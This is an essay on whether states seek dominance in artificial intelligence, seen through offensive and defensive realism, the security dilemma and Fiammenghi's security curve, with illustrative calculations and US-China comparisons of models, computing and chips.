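# Realism, hegemony and AI leadership: do states seek dominance or hold back?

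## What realists mean by power, hegemony and leadership in AI

Realism is a family of theories about international politics. Realists hold that states compete for power because no authority stands above them to protect them or enforce agreements, a condition they call anarchy. The branch that matters most here, structural realism, goes back to *Theory of International Politics* (1979) by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Structural realists explain international politics by anarchy and the distribution of power more than by leaders or ideologies. They disagree about how much power a state should want. Offensive realists, the best known of whom is John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago, think a state is safest with as much power as it can get. Defensive realists, including Waltz, think it is safest with enough to deter attack, because more provokes resistance.

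This dispute now extends to artificial intelligence. The US government titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In a passage quoted in Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Waltz wrote that "in international politics, success leads to failure", because when one state gathers excessive power, others line up against it. If Waltz is right, the governments now racing for AI risk provoking this opposition. But the tendency may be weaker than he believed, in which case the country that falls behind is the one in danger.

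### From anarchy to competition

In an interview for *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer said that Waltz's theory needs only two assumptions, that the system is anarchic and that states seek to survive. Mearsheimer adds three more: all great powers have some ability to attack, states can never be certain of one another's intentions, and great powers act rationally. In *Mearsheimer's World* (2002), a review of Mearsheimer's main book, Glenn Snyder judged that Waltz and most other realists would find little fault with the longer list. That slightly overstates the agreement, since Waltz explicitly declined to assume rationality, but the two schools do share the other assumptions.

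Two neighbouring states can end up competing even if each wants only to keep what it has. No outside authority can protect them, and each has forces that could hurt the other. Neither can be sure of the other's intentions or bind its next government, so each arms a little as insurance. Each then sees the other arming and responds by arming further. Both end up poorer and no safer, though neither was aggressive. Realists focus on relative power because a thousand tanks are plenty against a neighbour with two hundred but very little against one with ten thousand. Waltz argues in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that even a friendly or democratic neighbour does not remove the problem, because without an outside authority a friend may later become an enemy.

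In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) modeled this reasoning as Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the rest get nothing. For states, staying means disarming and chasing the rabbit means arming. Each state most prefers mutual disarmament, then being the only one armed, then everyone arming, and last being unarmed while another state is armed.

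Jervis only ranked these outcomes, but made-up scores show how the fear works. Suppose a state scores mutual disarmament 4, arming alone 3, mutual armament 2 and disarming alone 1, and let *p* be the chance that the other side stays disarmed. Staying disarmed is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so disarmament is the better bet only if *p* is above one half. If being caught unarmed would be ruinous and scores −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven eighths. The state values peace as much as before but needs far more trust to disarm. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation drove the problem more than anything else.

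He also found an official who had reasoned this way in writing. In a 1903 British army memorandum, the official considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured the railway. He did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

### The vocabulary of power

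Realists mostly use "power" to mean material capability. MIT's *Realism, Liberalism, and the Rise of China* (2025), a set of teaching notes, summarises Mearsheimer's distinction between potential power, which rests on population and wealth, and actual power, which is present military might. No single measure captures either. Christopher McCallion's *Grand strategy* (2024), an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, cites one common index that combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. The index does not include computing, so a lead in AI would directly raise a country's score only through the electricity its data centres use.

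A hegemon is a state so powerful that no other state in its region, or in the world, can seriously oppose it. Mearsheimer applies the word strictly, so a region with two great powers has no hegemon. Snyder reports that the only regional hegemon in modern history by this definition is the United States, which had achieved hegemony in the Western Hemisphere by 1900. Mearsheimer thinks global hegemony is nearly impossible unless one state gains such clear nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. He calls a state a potential hegemon if it is strong enough to have a good chance of defeating its neighbours one after another, if not all at once. The magazine India's World reports that he now ranks the United States first among the great powers, China a close second and Russia third, and that he sees China as a potential hegemon in East Asia.

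States that fear such a power can balance against it. Internal balancing means building up one's own strength, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against each other during the Cold War. External balancing means forming alliances, as Napoleon's enemies did repeatedly until they defeated him.

Balancing is a burden, however, and a threatened state may prefer to let another state carry it, which realists call buck-passing. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder 1990) repeats an example from Waltz, in which the French foreign minister told the British prime minister, when Hitler's army occupied the Rhineland in 1936, that this was Britain's chance to take the lead in opposing Germany. (This is Jack Snyder, not Glenn Snyder.) Buck-passing complicates any claim that balancing is automatic, because every threatened state can wait for another to act while the strong one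 grows stronger.

A state can also bandwagon, which means joining the stronger or threatening state instead of resisting it. Stephen Walt, a student of Waltz's, defined bandwagoning as alignment with the source of danger, which makes it sound like surrender. Schweller objected that this definition leaves out states that join the winner because they want something. Italy, for example, declared war on France in 1940 mainly for a share of the spoils rather than for protection from Germany. The objection affects how often one expects states to balance, because a researcher who looks only at threatened states will miss those that bandwagon for gain.

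The security dilemma is a spiral in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Before 1914 Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy put Germany's trade and colonies at risk, whether the British intended it or not. Realists disagree about how severe the dilemma is. Jervis thought it varied with how exposed a state was. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the Continent fairly calmly from its island, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Sebastian Rosato's *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026) argues that great powers are always in the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If Jervis is right, a state's response to a rival's lead in AI may depend on how exposed that lead leaves it, whereas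 on Rosato's account the degree of exposure would hardly change the state's behaviour.

### Leading in models, inputs and use

AI leadership can mean building the best models, controlling the inputs (above all advanced chips, the energy to run them and the minerals used in the hardware), or using AI widely in the economy and armed forces. A country can do one of these without the others. In realist terms, the inputs look like potential power, and military use comes closest to actual power. Most published rankings measure model quality, which is neither kind of power until someone uses the model.

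The United States leads in AI models, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), found that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart in performance. It credited the United States with 50 models and China with 30. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the 2024 figures as 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese, so China has been catching up in numbers too.

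The gap looks wider when measured in time. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average and never less than four. Both findings can be true because a gap of a few percent on a test can take months of work to close.

The gap narrowed further in the autumn of 2026. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks new models on his weblog, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to make it open-weight, so that anybody could download and run it. He noted that the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. By his account, no open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before.

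As of May 2025, according to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 percent. Those figures are a year and a half old and the shares may have changed, but a five-to-one lead is much bigger than any in the model rankings. The United States also leads in investment. Caixin Global puts private AI investment there at $285.9 billion, about half of the $581.7 billion it reports for AI investment overall. China, however, generates more electricity than any other country and refines most of the world's rare earths. Segal also credits it with training close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented. Realists have long worried about depending on a rival for such inputs. Jervis attributed part of Japan's drive into China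 and Southeast Asia before the Second World War to its need for supplies that no international authority could guarantee.

Use is the hardest of the three to count. China leads in robots, according to the Stanford index. Chinese developers also compete on price and openness. Kimi costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, by Willison's comparison, although OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as Kimi. A business that picks an open-weight model gives up little in quality, since Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) suggested in July that companies can get most of what they need from cheap models that they control. If so, the country with the best model need not be the one whose models the world uses.

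Segal notes that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran. China has spent a decade on what it calls military-civil fusion, a plan to move technologies such as AI quickly from civilian firms to its army. Both countries are clearly adopting AI for war, but these examples don't show how much fighting power AI has added.

AI dominance would be a lead so large and lasting that rivals could not offset it. A lead of a few months in models is leadership but falls short of dominance. The American share of computing power comes closer to dominance, if it lasts.

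### Behaviour, outcomes and advice

What states do about AI, what happens to those that seek dominance, and what states would be wise to do are separate questions, though they are easily confused. If the American government sought dominance in AI, that would be a fact about its behaviour. Whether other states then balanced against it, and whether their balancing worked, would be facts about outcomes. Seeking dominance could be unwise even if every great power in America's position would do the same.

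Defensive and offensive realism differ in what they try to explain. In *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer describes Waltz's defensive realism as a theory of outcomes. By his account, Waltz thinks states should seek only an "appropriate" amount of power, knows that many have sought far more, and leaves that foolish behaviour to a separate theory of foreign policy. Waltz can therefore say that Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany acted foolishly in trying to dominate their regions, and that he never claimed states would act wisely. Mearsheimer calls this an escape hatch. He accepts that defensive realism may be good advice but denies that it describes how states act, and he claims to explain both behaviour and outcomes with his own theory, offensive realism.

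An American drive for AI dominance would support Mearsheimer's theory, but it would not refute Waltz's, which has to be judged by how the drive ended. Evidence against Mearsheimer would be a great power that could safely have taken a commanding lead in AI and chose not to.

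## Why offensive realists expect states to seek dominance

Mearsheimer doubts that a great power would pass up a chance to become the hegemon. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that no state can tell when it has enough power to be safe. His five starting assumptions explain why states fear each other, but they don't by themselves show that states will seek dominance, because a frightened state might settle for parity with its rivals.

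### No known margin of safety

He adds that a state that wants a safe margin over its neighbours has to know how wide the margin must be, and it may find out only when a war tests it. He also argues, as a reviewer of the book wrote in New Left Review, that no power can predict what its rival will be capable of in a decade or two.

Suppose a state is one and a half times as strong as its rival and its strength grows by 2 percent a year. If the rival's strength grows by 3 percent a year, the rival needs more than forty years to catch up. At 6 percent, it needs between ten and eleven. A government that cannot predict its rival's growth rate does not know how long its lead will last.

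Mearsheimer concludes that a state is safest when it has no serious rival. He writes that "only a misguided state would pass up an opportunity to become hegemon" because it thought it was already strong enough. Snyder reports Mearsheimer's claim that a state with a marked advantage will behave more aggressively than one facing powerful opponents, because it has the means as well as the motive. Waltz draws the opposite conclusion from much the same premises.

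Mearsheimer expects great powers to expand only when an opportunity arises and the benefits clearly exceed the risks and costs, and to wait otherwise. In a 1990 article, he argued that hegemony is rare because the costs of expansion usually exceed the benefits before a state achieves domination.

### Oceans and regional hegemony

Geography also limits how far a state can extend its dominance. Mearsheimer argues that it is very hard to land an army on a defended shore across a large body of water, which he calls the stopping power of water. In a talk that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in May, he said a Chinese force crossing the Taiwan Strait would travel in slow ships bunched together, with submarines below and drones above finding targets for missiles and artillery. A state seeking global hegemony would have to make such crossings repeatedly, so he expects great powers to aim for hegemony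 in their own region. Joshua Byun of Boston College, who is writing a book with him, said in the same talk that a regional hegemon must be able to easily defeat any plausible combination of its neighbours in a conventional war.

Mearsheimer uses the difficulty of invading across oceans to explain two cases that don't seem to fit his theory. The United States in 1900 and Britain at its nineteenth-century peak both had ample power, yet neither tried to conquer Europe. Snyder was not convinced that water explains this. Japan successfully invaded the Asian mainland, which Mearsheimer attributes to the weakness of Russia and China. If so, the strength of the defenders may matter more than the water, or the Americans and British may simply not have wanted to expand.

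A state that has achieved hegemony in its own region should then try to stop other states from achieving it in theirs. This puzzles even some realists, because if an ocean protects Europe from America, an ocean should also protect America from a hegemon in Asia. When an audience member asked about this in May, Mearsheimer replied that a hegemon without local rivals is "free to roam". It could station forces in a friendly country near the United States without having to invade by sea. The Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba even though it was never a regional hegemon. He thinks the Americans could deal with this because the Soviets were occupied in Europe, whereas a China that dominated East Asia would have no rivals in its own region to occupy it.

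The evidence for this part of the theory is thin. Byun acknowledged that nobody can test it directly, because there have never been two regional hegemons at once. He and Mearsheimer instead look at states that came close. In June 1915, for example, the German ambassador in Washington cabled Berlin that Germany was safe from American aggression as long as the Mexican question remained prominent. Germany clearly saw the value of trouble near the American border, though it was too busy in Europe to cause much. According to Byun, everyone at a 2024 workshop of fourteen realists except him and Mearsheimer thought a second regional hegemon would be at most a moderate threat to the United States.

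### The nuclear exception and AI

Mearsheimer argues that global hegemony is nearly impossible unless a state gains clear nuclear superiority. Oceans don't protect other states from such a power, because its missiles can cross them and it doesn't need to land an army. According to New Left Review, he describes nuclear superiority as the overriding American goal once the Soviet Union became the main adversary.

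Other writers have made claims about AI that resemble this exception. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) disputes the view that the first nation with smarter-than-human AI will dominate the global order, "possibly forever". NonZero Newsletter describes the related idea that superintelligence could in theory let one country utterly dominate others that are only months behind. Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with scale, but that this is not a given.

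A lead in AI would work like nuclear superiority only if it took away rivals' ability to retaliate, perhaps by letting the leader find and disable their missiles before launch. Better models alone would not be enough, because a country seven months behind in AI can still destroy the leader's cities if its nuclear forces are intact. The leader would also have to turn its advantage into usable weapons before its rivals caught up.

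AI might also extend a state's influence across oceans by making other countries dependent on its technology. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay translated in 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argue that the United States and China can make every state that wants advanced AI dependent on them, without alliances or coercion. Byun's definition of hegemony depends on winning a conventional war, so this would not qualify. But he also said that the main political effect of hegemony is that neighbours moderate their foreign policies to avoid punishment. A supplier that could cut off a country's AI might get some of that deference from across an ocean. It would get much less if the customer could switch to a rival supplier or to an open-weight model running on its own machines.

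### What Mearsheimer has said about AI

Mearsheimer has treated AI as one more source of power. In *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong*, an October interview for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Liu, Zhao and Yang (2024) asked him whether AI could change the tragedy of great power politics. He said no, because the tragedy comes from the lack of an authority above states, and AI does not create one. He thought AI could significantly change how states compete, as nuclear weapons did, but noted that the United States and China compete in a nuclear world just as the United States and Japan did before nuclear weapons existed.

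That answer works well if several great powers have AI, but it is harder to reconcile with his nuclear exception. If AI ever gave one state global hegemony, that state would come close to being the higher authority that states now lack, though it would hardly be neutral.

In the May 2026 talk he counted technology as part of wealth, and therefore as part of potential power. He complained that American engagement had enriched China, which has four times as many people as the United States, and let it develop "sophisticated technologies like AI", and that this would eventually produce a huge amount of military power. South China Morning Post's *Navigating the Leviathans* (2026), a promotional account of an event with him in Hong Kong that June, describes high-stakes technology competition between the two countries as persistent but does not quote him on AI.

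His longest-range forecast depends more on population than on technology. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), as India's World summarises it, he expects the United States, China and Russia to remain the three great powers until 2076. He does not expect China to overtake the United States, because China's population is shrinking and ageing while the United States can add to its population through immigration. AI could upset this forecast without giving any state a decisive lead, because a shrinking population will matter less if machines do much of the work of soldiers and workers.

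### What the theory implies for leaders and followers in AI

These predictions about AI extend Mearsheimer's theory and are not his own. The United States, the current leader in AI, is already a regional hegemon, and Snyder notes that in Mearsheimer's theory states seek power less strongly once they reach that position. Under the theory, Washington still has reason to stay ahead of China, to keep it from dominating East Asia. If AI could make global hegemony possible, as nuclear superiority might, Washington would also have reason to seek a lead over every other state, including its allies.

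In either case the leader should keep widening its lead, because it cannot know what margin is safe. It should also deny rivals the inputs they need, even at some cost to itself, as the United States does with export controls on advanced chips. *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (Slenzok, 2025) attributes to Mearsheimer the view that protectionism is often justified if the other power loses more. If a ban on chip sales costs the seller $2 billion and the buyer $5 billion, both are poorer, but the seller has gained $3 billion relative to the buyer.

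Offensive realists would also expect the leader to distrust agreements to limit AI. In May, a questioner suggested to Mearsheimer that two regional hegemons could agree to stay out of each other's regions and punish any breach tit for tat. Mearsheimer answered that the side that broke the deal first would gain too much, because it could move the competition into the other's region. A government that feared secret training runs could reason the same way about AI. Some American analysts, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose such agreements outright. In June, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Offensive realists would expect this, but it is weak evidence for their theory, since governments may also fail to agree because compliance is hard to check.

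A great power that is behind should try to catch up rather than align itself with the leader. Mearsheimer thinks great powers rarely bandwagon in this way because it gives the stronger partner still more power. A great power that cannot catch up yet should lie low until its chances improve. Smaller states may have no choice but to rely on someone else's AI. Mearsheimer said in May that if he advised Xi Jinping, he would tell him to push the United States out of East Asia. By extension, China should care most about AI that helps it against American forces and its neighbours there. Mearsheimer advises Washington to contain China but make almost no attempt to roll back the power it already has, which is milder advice than one might expect from his theory.

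### Objections and replies

Snyder's main objection is that Mearsheimer's conclusion does not follow from his premises without an unstated assumption, that great powers value security much more highly than Waltz's states do. Snyder suggests thinking of security as the probability that nobody will violate a state's core interests over some period. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that three successive increases in power raise this probability from 90 percent to 95, then 97, then 98, and that each requires giving up 3 units of other things the state wants. If the state values complete security at 100 units, the increases are worth 5, 2 and 1, so it pursues only the first. If it values complete security at 1,000, they are worth 50, 20 and 10, so it pursues all three. Mearsheimer and Waltz therefore disagree about what states want, even though both explain politics by the structure of the system.

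Mearsheimer can reply that the gains in safety need not shrink, because removing the last serious rival may add more than all the earlier steps. But this holds only if the attempt succeeds, and Slenzok accuses him of confusing having hegemony with bidding for it. Slenzok counts five bids in Mearsheimer's history. Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and Japan all failed, and only the United States, which had weak neighbours, succeeded. Snyder reports that Mearsheimer's answer is that the losers took calculated risks and came close. That makes their decisions easier to understand, but it is an odd defence of a theory in which states put survival first.

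Slenzok's more basic objection is that the theory treats survival as an absolute goal. Governments also want schools, transport and prosperity, and extra security is worth less to a state that is already fairly safe. He thinks the United States, Russia and China are exceptionally safe from invasion. He also objects to the theory's worst-case reasoning. Canadians cannot be certain that the United States will not invade, but they have good reason to think it won't. In a 2023 book with Sebastian Rosato, Mearsheimer replied that states differ from firms, which may gladly merge if it is profitable, because "political entities exist in order to exist".

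This explains why states resist being absorbed by others, but not why they should sacrifice anything for a little more safety. New Left Review adds that defeated great powers have rarely disappeared. France survived Waterloo largely intact, and Germany after 1945 was the only great power that the victors really broke up.

In Mearsheimer's theory, states weigh the costs and risks of expansion, though he says little about the civilian goods they give up. This omission matters less for AI than for tanks, because spending on chips and models can also make a country richer. A government that cared only about prosperity and not security might therefore want to lead in AI, so a government's desire to lead is poor evidence for offensive realism.

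Snyder also doubts that any evidence could count against the theory. Four of Mearsheimer's six cases, Japan, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, were among the most aggressive states. Mearsheimer explains Germany's lack of expansion between 1871 and 1900 by saying that its rivals deterred it, but by that reasoning any state that holds back could be waiting for a better opportunity. He does concede that his theory failed at least once, because it cannot explain why Germany passed up the chance to attack an isolated France in 1905, after Japan had defeated Russia. A similar counterexample in AI would require evidence, independent of a state's restraint, that the state could have taken the lead at a tolerable risk.

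## Why defensive realists warn against seeking too much power

Like Mearsheimer, Waltz thought weakness was dangerous, but he also thought a state could have too much power. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he reasoned that a weak state may invite an attack that greater strength would have deterred, while a dominant state may lead others to "increase their arms and pool their efforts" against it. Sensible leaders therefore try to have an "appropriate amount" of power.

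Waltz disagreed with Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of an earlier generation, who thought that rational statesmen always strive for more power and saw power as an end in itself. Waltz saw power only as a means to security, so in his view a state has no reason to want more power if it would make the state less secure. Whether more power makes a state more secure depends largely on how other states react.

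Waltz never said how much power is appropriate. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer (2009) takes him to mean that a state should be somewhat stronger than its likely rivals, though he admits he could not find a passage where Waltz says so outright. Waltz wrote in his 1979 book that states care first about keeping their position in the system. He also thought that war might have been "good business" before 1789 but had seldom been profitable since. A defensive realist can therefore approve of a lead in AI, as long as it isn't so large that other states feel they have to counter it.

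### Why good intentions are not enough

Waltz doubted that a dominant state could avoid opposition by behaving well. In 2000, when the United States had no serious rival, he wrote that weaker states would worry about a dominant power's future behaviour even if it acted with moderation. Americans might think they were acting for peace and justice, he argued, but they defined those words to their own liking. He saw little evidence of American self-restraint over the previous century in Central America, where no other power had been strong enough to check the United States. America's founders had warned against unchecked power at home, and Waltz saw no reason why it should be less dangerous abroad.

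Whether a state's safety threatens others also depends on what makes it safe. Jervis argued that a country can be safe because it is hard to conquer, as an island is, without menacing anyone. But a country that is safe because it is stronger than most others can use that strength against them, and they can do little to restrain it, so they grow worried and arm. By the same reasoning, a lead in AI that only helped a country repair flaws in its own software should not frighten its neighbours much, but they would have more reason to worry if it also let the country break into their systems.

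Dominant powers also tend to take on too much, which Waltz thought weakened them in the long run. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found a new region that Britain had to guard because it supposedly protected the gateways of India, and that those gateways were getting further and further away from India. A government that considers AI vital to its security could likewise start treating foreign chip factories and mines as things it must defend.

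### When the danger is worse

Waltz's warning applies to any dominant state, but how strongly other states react can vary a good deal. Jervis thought this depended partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

Whether an arms race dies out depends partly on how much a country must spend to offset its rival's new weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that one country spends $100 billion on weapons and its rival can restore its own safety by spending half as much. The rival spends $50 billion, the first country responds with $25 billion, and the race dies out before their combined spending reaches $200 billion. If each side must instead spend one and a half times what the other just spent, the responses are $150 billion, $225 billion and about $338 billion,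 and they keep growing until one side runs out of money.

Whether attack has the advantage also affects whether a state should strike first. Before 1914, according to Jervis, most European leaders had concluded from Bismarck's quick victories that it did. They kept military spending high and committed themselves to allies in advance, and when war seemed likely they felt great pressure to move first. But trenches and machine guns gave defense the advantage. If the leaders had known this, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Their beliefs about attack led to the arms race and the rush to war. This is a reason to pay attention to what governments believe about AI as well as to what it can do.

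Jervis's other variable is whether a state can show that its weapons are defensive. His best example is nuclear missiles. Land-based missiles can destroy an enemy's missiles in a surprise attack or its cities in retaliation, so a rival cannot tell which use their owner has in mind. Submarine-launched missiles are of little use against other submarines, and a state needs anti-submarine forces to threaten those. A state that only wants to deter attack can therefore build as many missile submarines as it likes and show its intentions by not pursuing anti-submarine warfare. Jervis acknowledged that this signal is imperfect, because a state may study how to hunt submarines to protect its own.

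He combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

- Attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive from defensive arms. This is the most dangerous world, and Europe before 1914 came close to it.
- Defence has the advantage but the arms look alike. Jervis thought most of history was like this. States still alarm each other, but they can often live with it.
- Attack has the advantage but the arms differ. Peaceful states can choose different weapons from aggressors, and they get some warning when another state starts preparing to attack.
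- Defence has the advantage and the arms differ. States are then doubly safe.

AI seems more like the land-based missile than the submarine. A data centre that trains a model to find and repair software flaws can also train one to exploit them, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing. If so, the United States and China are in one of the first two worlds, and which one depends largely on whether AI favours attack.

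Charles Glaser, a political scientist at George Washington University, built a fuller theory from similar ideas and summarised it in the university's magazine, GW Research (2011). He argued that a state choosing between competition and cooperation should consider its own motives, its power, how easy it is to attack, and what it knows about its rival's motives. For example, the United States worries more about a possible Iranian bomb than about the British nuclear arsenal because it is confident that Britain only wants security. Cooperation can also provide new information about motives, because a rival that answers restraint with restraint shows that it is not driven by greed.

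Glaser concluded that the international system does not generally push great powers to compete. An arms race may sometimes be a state's best option, because not racing would be even more dangerous. But he judged that three big races left the states that chose them less secure: Germany's naval race with Britain at the start of the twentieth century, Japan's with the United States in the 1930s, and the American decision to put several warheads on each missile in the 1970s. Jervis warned in 1978 that if both sides relied on land-based missiles with several warheads, each would again have a strong incentive to strike first.

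In 2011 Glaser was fairly optimistic about relations between the United States and China. The Pacific and their nuclear weapons let both defend their vital interests, so neither needed to be alarmed by the other's growth. He made an exception for Taiwan, which China wants to integrate with the mainland, and he warned both governments, especially the American one, against reading too much into the other's actions. Later American controls on chip exports suggest that Washington was less relaxed than he advised. That doesn't make his advice wrong, because he was describing what a rational state should do, and he thought great powers had often acted otherwise.

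### The security curve

If both weakness and excessive strength are dangerous, a state's security should rise with its power and then fall. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), took this pattern from Waltz's remarks and added a third stage in which security rises again. He measures power as a state's capabilities relative to other states', and security as its probability of survival.

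In the first stage the state is fairly weak, and any growth helps it. Its allies are glad to have a stronger partner. Its enemies may dislike its growth, but organising a coalition against it is still more trouble than the threat justifies.

The middle stage begins once the state and its allies are strong enough to discourage attack. More strength is now of little use to the allies, and some leave because they fear their partner's control over them more than they fear the enemy. Neutral states realise they will have to submit to either side if it wins outright, so they stop being neutral. This encourages the state's enemies, and eventually the state loses more than it gains by growing. Fiammenghi calls the peak before this decline the security threshold, and he identifies it with Waltz's appropriate amount of power. Germany seems to have passed this threshold. A web of agreements protected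 it in 1887, under Bismarck, but by 1908 it was less secure despite being much stronger.

In the third stage, the state is so strong that no coalition can defeat it. Other states therefore bandwagon with it, and its security rises again.

Fiammenghi puts the first threshold at about one third of the military capabilities in the system, based on a study of when European powers began to balance against the strongest state on the continent. He puts the second at about 45 percent. In principle it should be half, since a state with more than half is stronger than all the others together, but he sets it lower because alliances are hard to organise and never combine their members' strength perfectly. Both figures are rough, and he adds that the first threshold should be higher when there are only two great powers, because each will naturally have a large share. That matters if the competition in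 AI is mainly between the United States and China.

Segal puts the US share of AI computing at 75 percent, but no one has shown that computing converts into military strength at anything like a one-to-one rate. If it did, the United States would be far past both thresholds.

On this account, Mearsheimer and Waltz can both be right, at different points on the curve. A state in the first stage should expand, and a state near the first threshold should usually be content with what it has. A state already past that threshold faces a harder choice between retreating and pushing on towards the point where nobody can oppose it. Fiammenghi insists that pushing on can be rational. Staying near the first threshold is precarious too, because new powers may rise and old ones recover. He concedes in a footnote that his curve may be "just a sophisticated version of offensive realism".

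A state that keeps seeking power can try to make its rise less alarming by hiding its aims, appealing to an ideology or paying others to accept it. His example of successful payment is American aid for Europe's recovery after 1945. A leader in AI could similarly share models and chips with countries that might otherwise oppose it. But those countries have reason to be suspicious, because once the leader is too strong to resist, it no longer needs to give them anything. States that foresee this may turn against it while they still can.

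Fiammenghi judged in 2011 that no state was balancing against the United States because it had already passed the second threshold. The Soviet Union had roughly balanced it for decades and then collapsed, so other states never had a chance to resist an American rise through the middle stage. This route was unusual, and it offers little encouragement to a state that would have to rise in full view of its rivals.

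The curve has some weaknesses as a guide to AI. Fiammenghi sets aside internal balancing, but China is balancing internally by trying to build its own models and chips. The curve can account for this if a rival's successful buildup reduces the leader's share of power and moves it back along the curve, but then the leader may never reach the third stage. Fiammenghi also acknowledges that nuclear weapons could change the curve's shape. A state that can destroy any attacker's cities may be safe at almost any level of power, which would make the middle stage less dangerous and the third less valuable.

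The theory also risks explaining almost any behaviour if a researcher can decide afterwards where a state was on the curve. Expansion would fit the first stage, caution the peak, and a failure to balance the third stage. Fiammenghi saw this risk and wrote that nobody should move the thresholds to suit the outcome.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the shares of power do not correspond to Fiammenghi's thresholds. A leader has a share *s* of world power, and four equal rivals divide the rest. The leader fights either one rival alone or all four together, and loses with probability *r*²/(*r*² + *s*²), where *r* is the opposing side's strength.

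If a leader has 40 percent of world power and four rivals have 15 percent each, the leader's probability of surviving a war is 0.877 against one rival and 0.308 against all four, who together have 60 percent. If the probability of the rivals combining is 0.2, the leader's overall security is 0.8 × 0.877 + 0.2 × 0.308, or about 0.76. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Leader's share | Survives against one rival | Survives against all four | Chance that all four combine | Leader's security |
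|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.877 | 0.308 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.989 | 0.845 | 0.3 | 0.95 |

As the leader's share grows from 40 to 50 percent, it becomes more likely to win a war against one rival or against all four. Yet it is less secure, because it is now much more likely to have to fight all four at once. At 70 percent, some rivals have given up on resistance and the leader is safer than ever.

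The fall in security depends entirely on how readily the rivals combine. If the chance of a full coalition at 50 percent were below about 0.4, the leader would be safer there than at 40 percent, and Waltz's warning would not apply. Security in the third stage depends less on whether the rivals combine. At 70 percent, the leader's security would be about 0.85 even if all four were certain to do so.

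A leader that expects several wars may therefore do better by going through the dangerous middle stage. If it stays at 40 percent, its chance of survival is 0.58 over two wars and 0.44 over three. If it fights the first war at 50 percent and the rest at 70, its chance is 0.56 over two wars and 0.53 over three. But if it is stuck at 50 percent for two wars instead of one, trying to reach 70 percent is worth it only if the leader expects at least five wars.

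Waltz's warning applies only in the middle stage, so a state that believes AI can carry it into the third stage has a reason to ignore the warning, especially if it expects to get there before its rivals can organise. A government that expects slow progress, or expects its rivals to copy each advance within months, should take the warning more seriously. A government that wrongly expects a breakthrough to take it to 70 percent may end up at 50 percent with everyone against it.

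### Reckless states

Waltz did not assume that states are rational, so his theory allows for states that ignore his advice. "I don't like the word rationality. I'll admit it," he said at a conference in 2008, according to Mearsheimer. He relied instead on selection, in which states that follow successful practices tend to rise and those that don't tend to fail, much as badly run firms go out of business.

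Mearsheimer thinks Waltz weakened his theory more than he realised by leaving state behaviour unexplained. Outcomes depend largely on what great powers do, and if great powers are often foolish, some of them will be foolish about balancing. They may misread the danger, respond too late or join the aggressor. Mearsheimer cites the failure to stop Hitler in the 1930s. A coalition eventually defeated Germany, but Mearsheimer thinks Germany nearly knocked the Soviet Union out of the war in 1941, and would then have dominated Europe.

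This is a good argument against the idea that balancing is automatic. It does less damage to the claim that bids for hegemony usually fail, which can be true even if some states aren't sensible. Fiammenghi points out that many states joined Napoleon, but Denmark and Saxony hardly affected France's security, whereas Britain, Austria and Russia did. A few determined great powers may be enough to stop a bid for hegemony. Similarly, the number of countries that buy the AI leader's models is a poor measure of its security if the one rival able to compete with it refuses to buy them.

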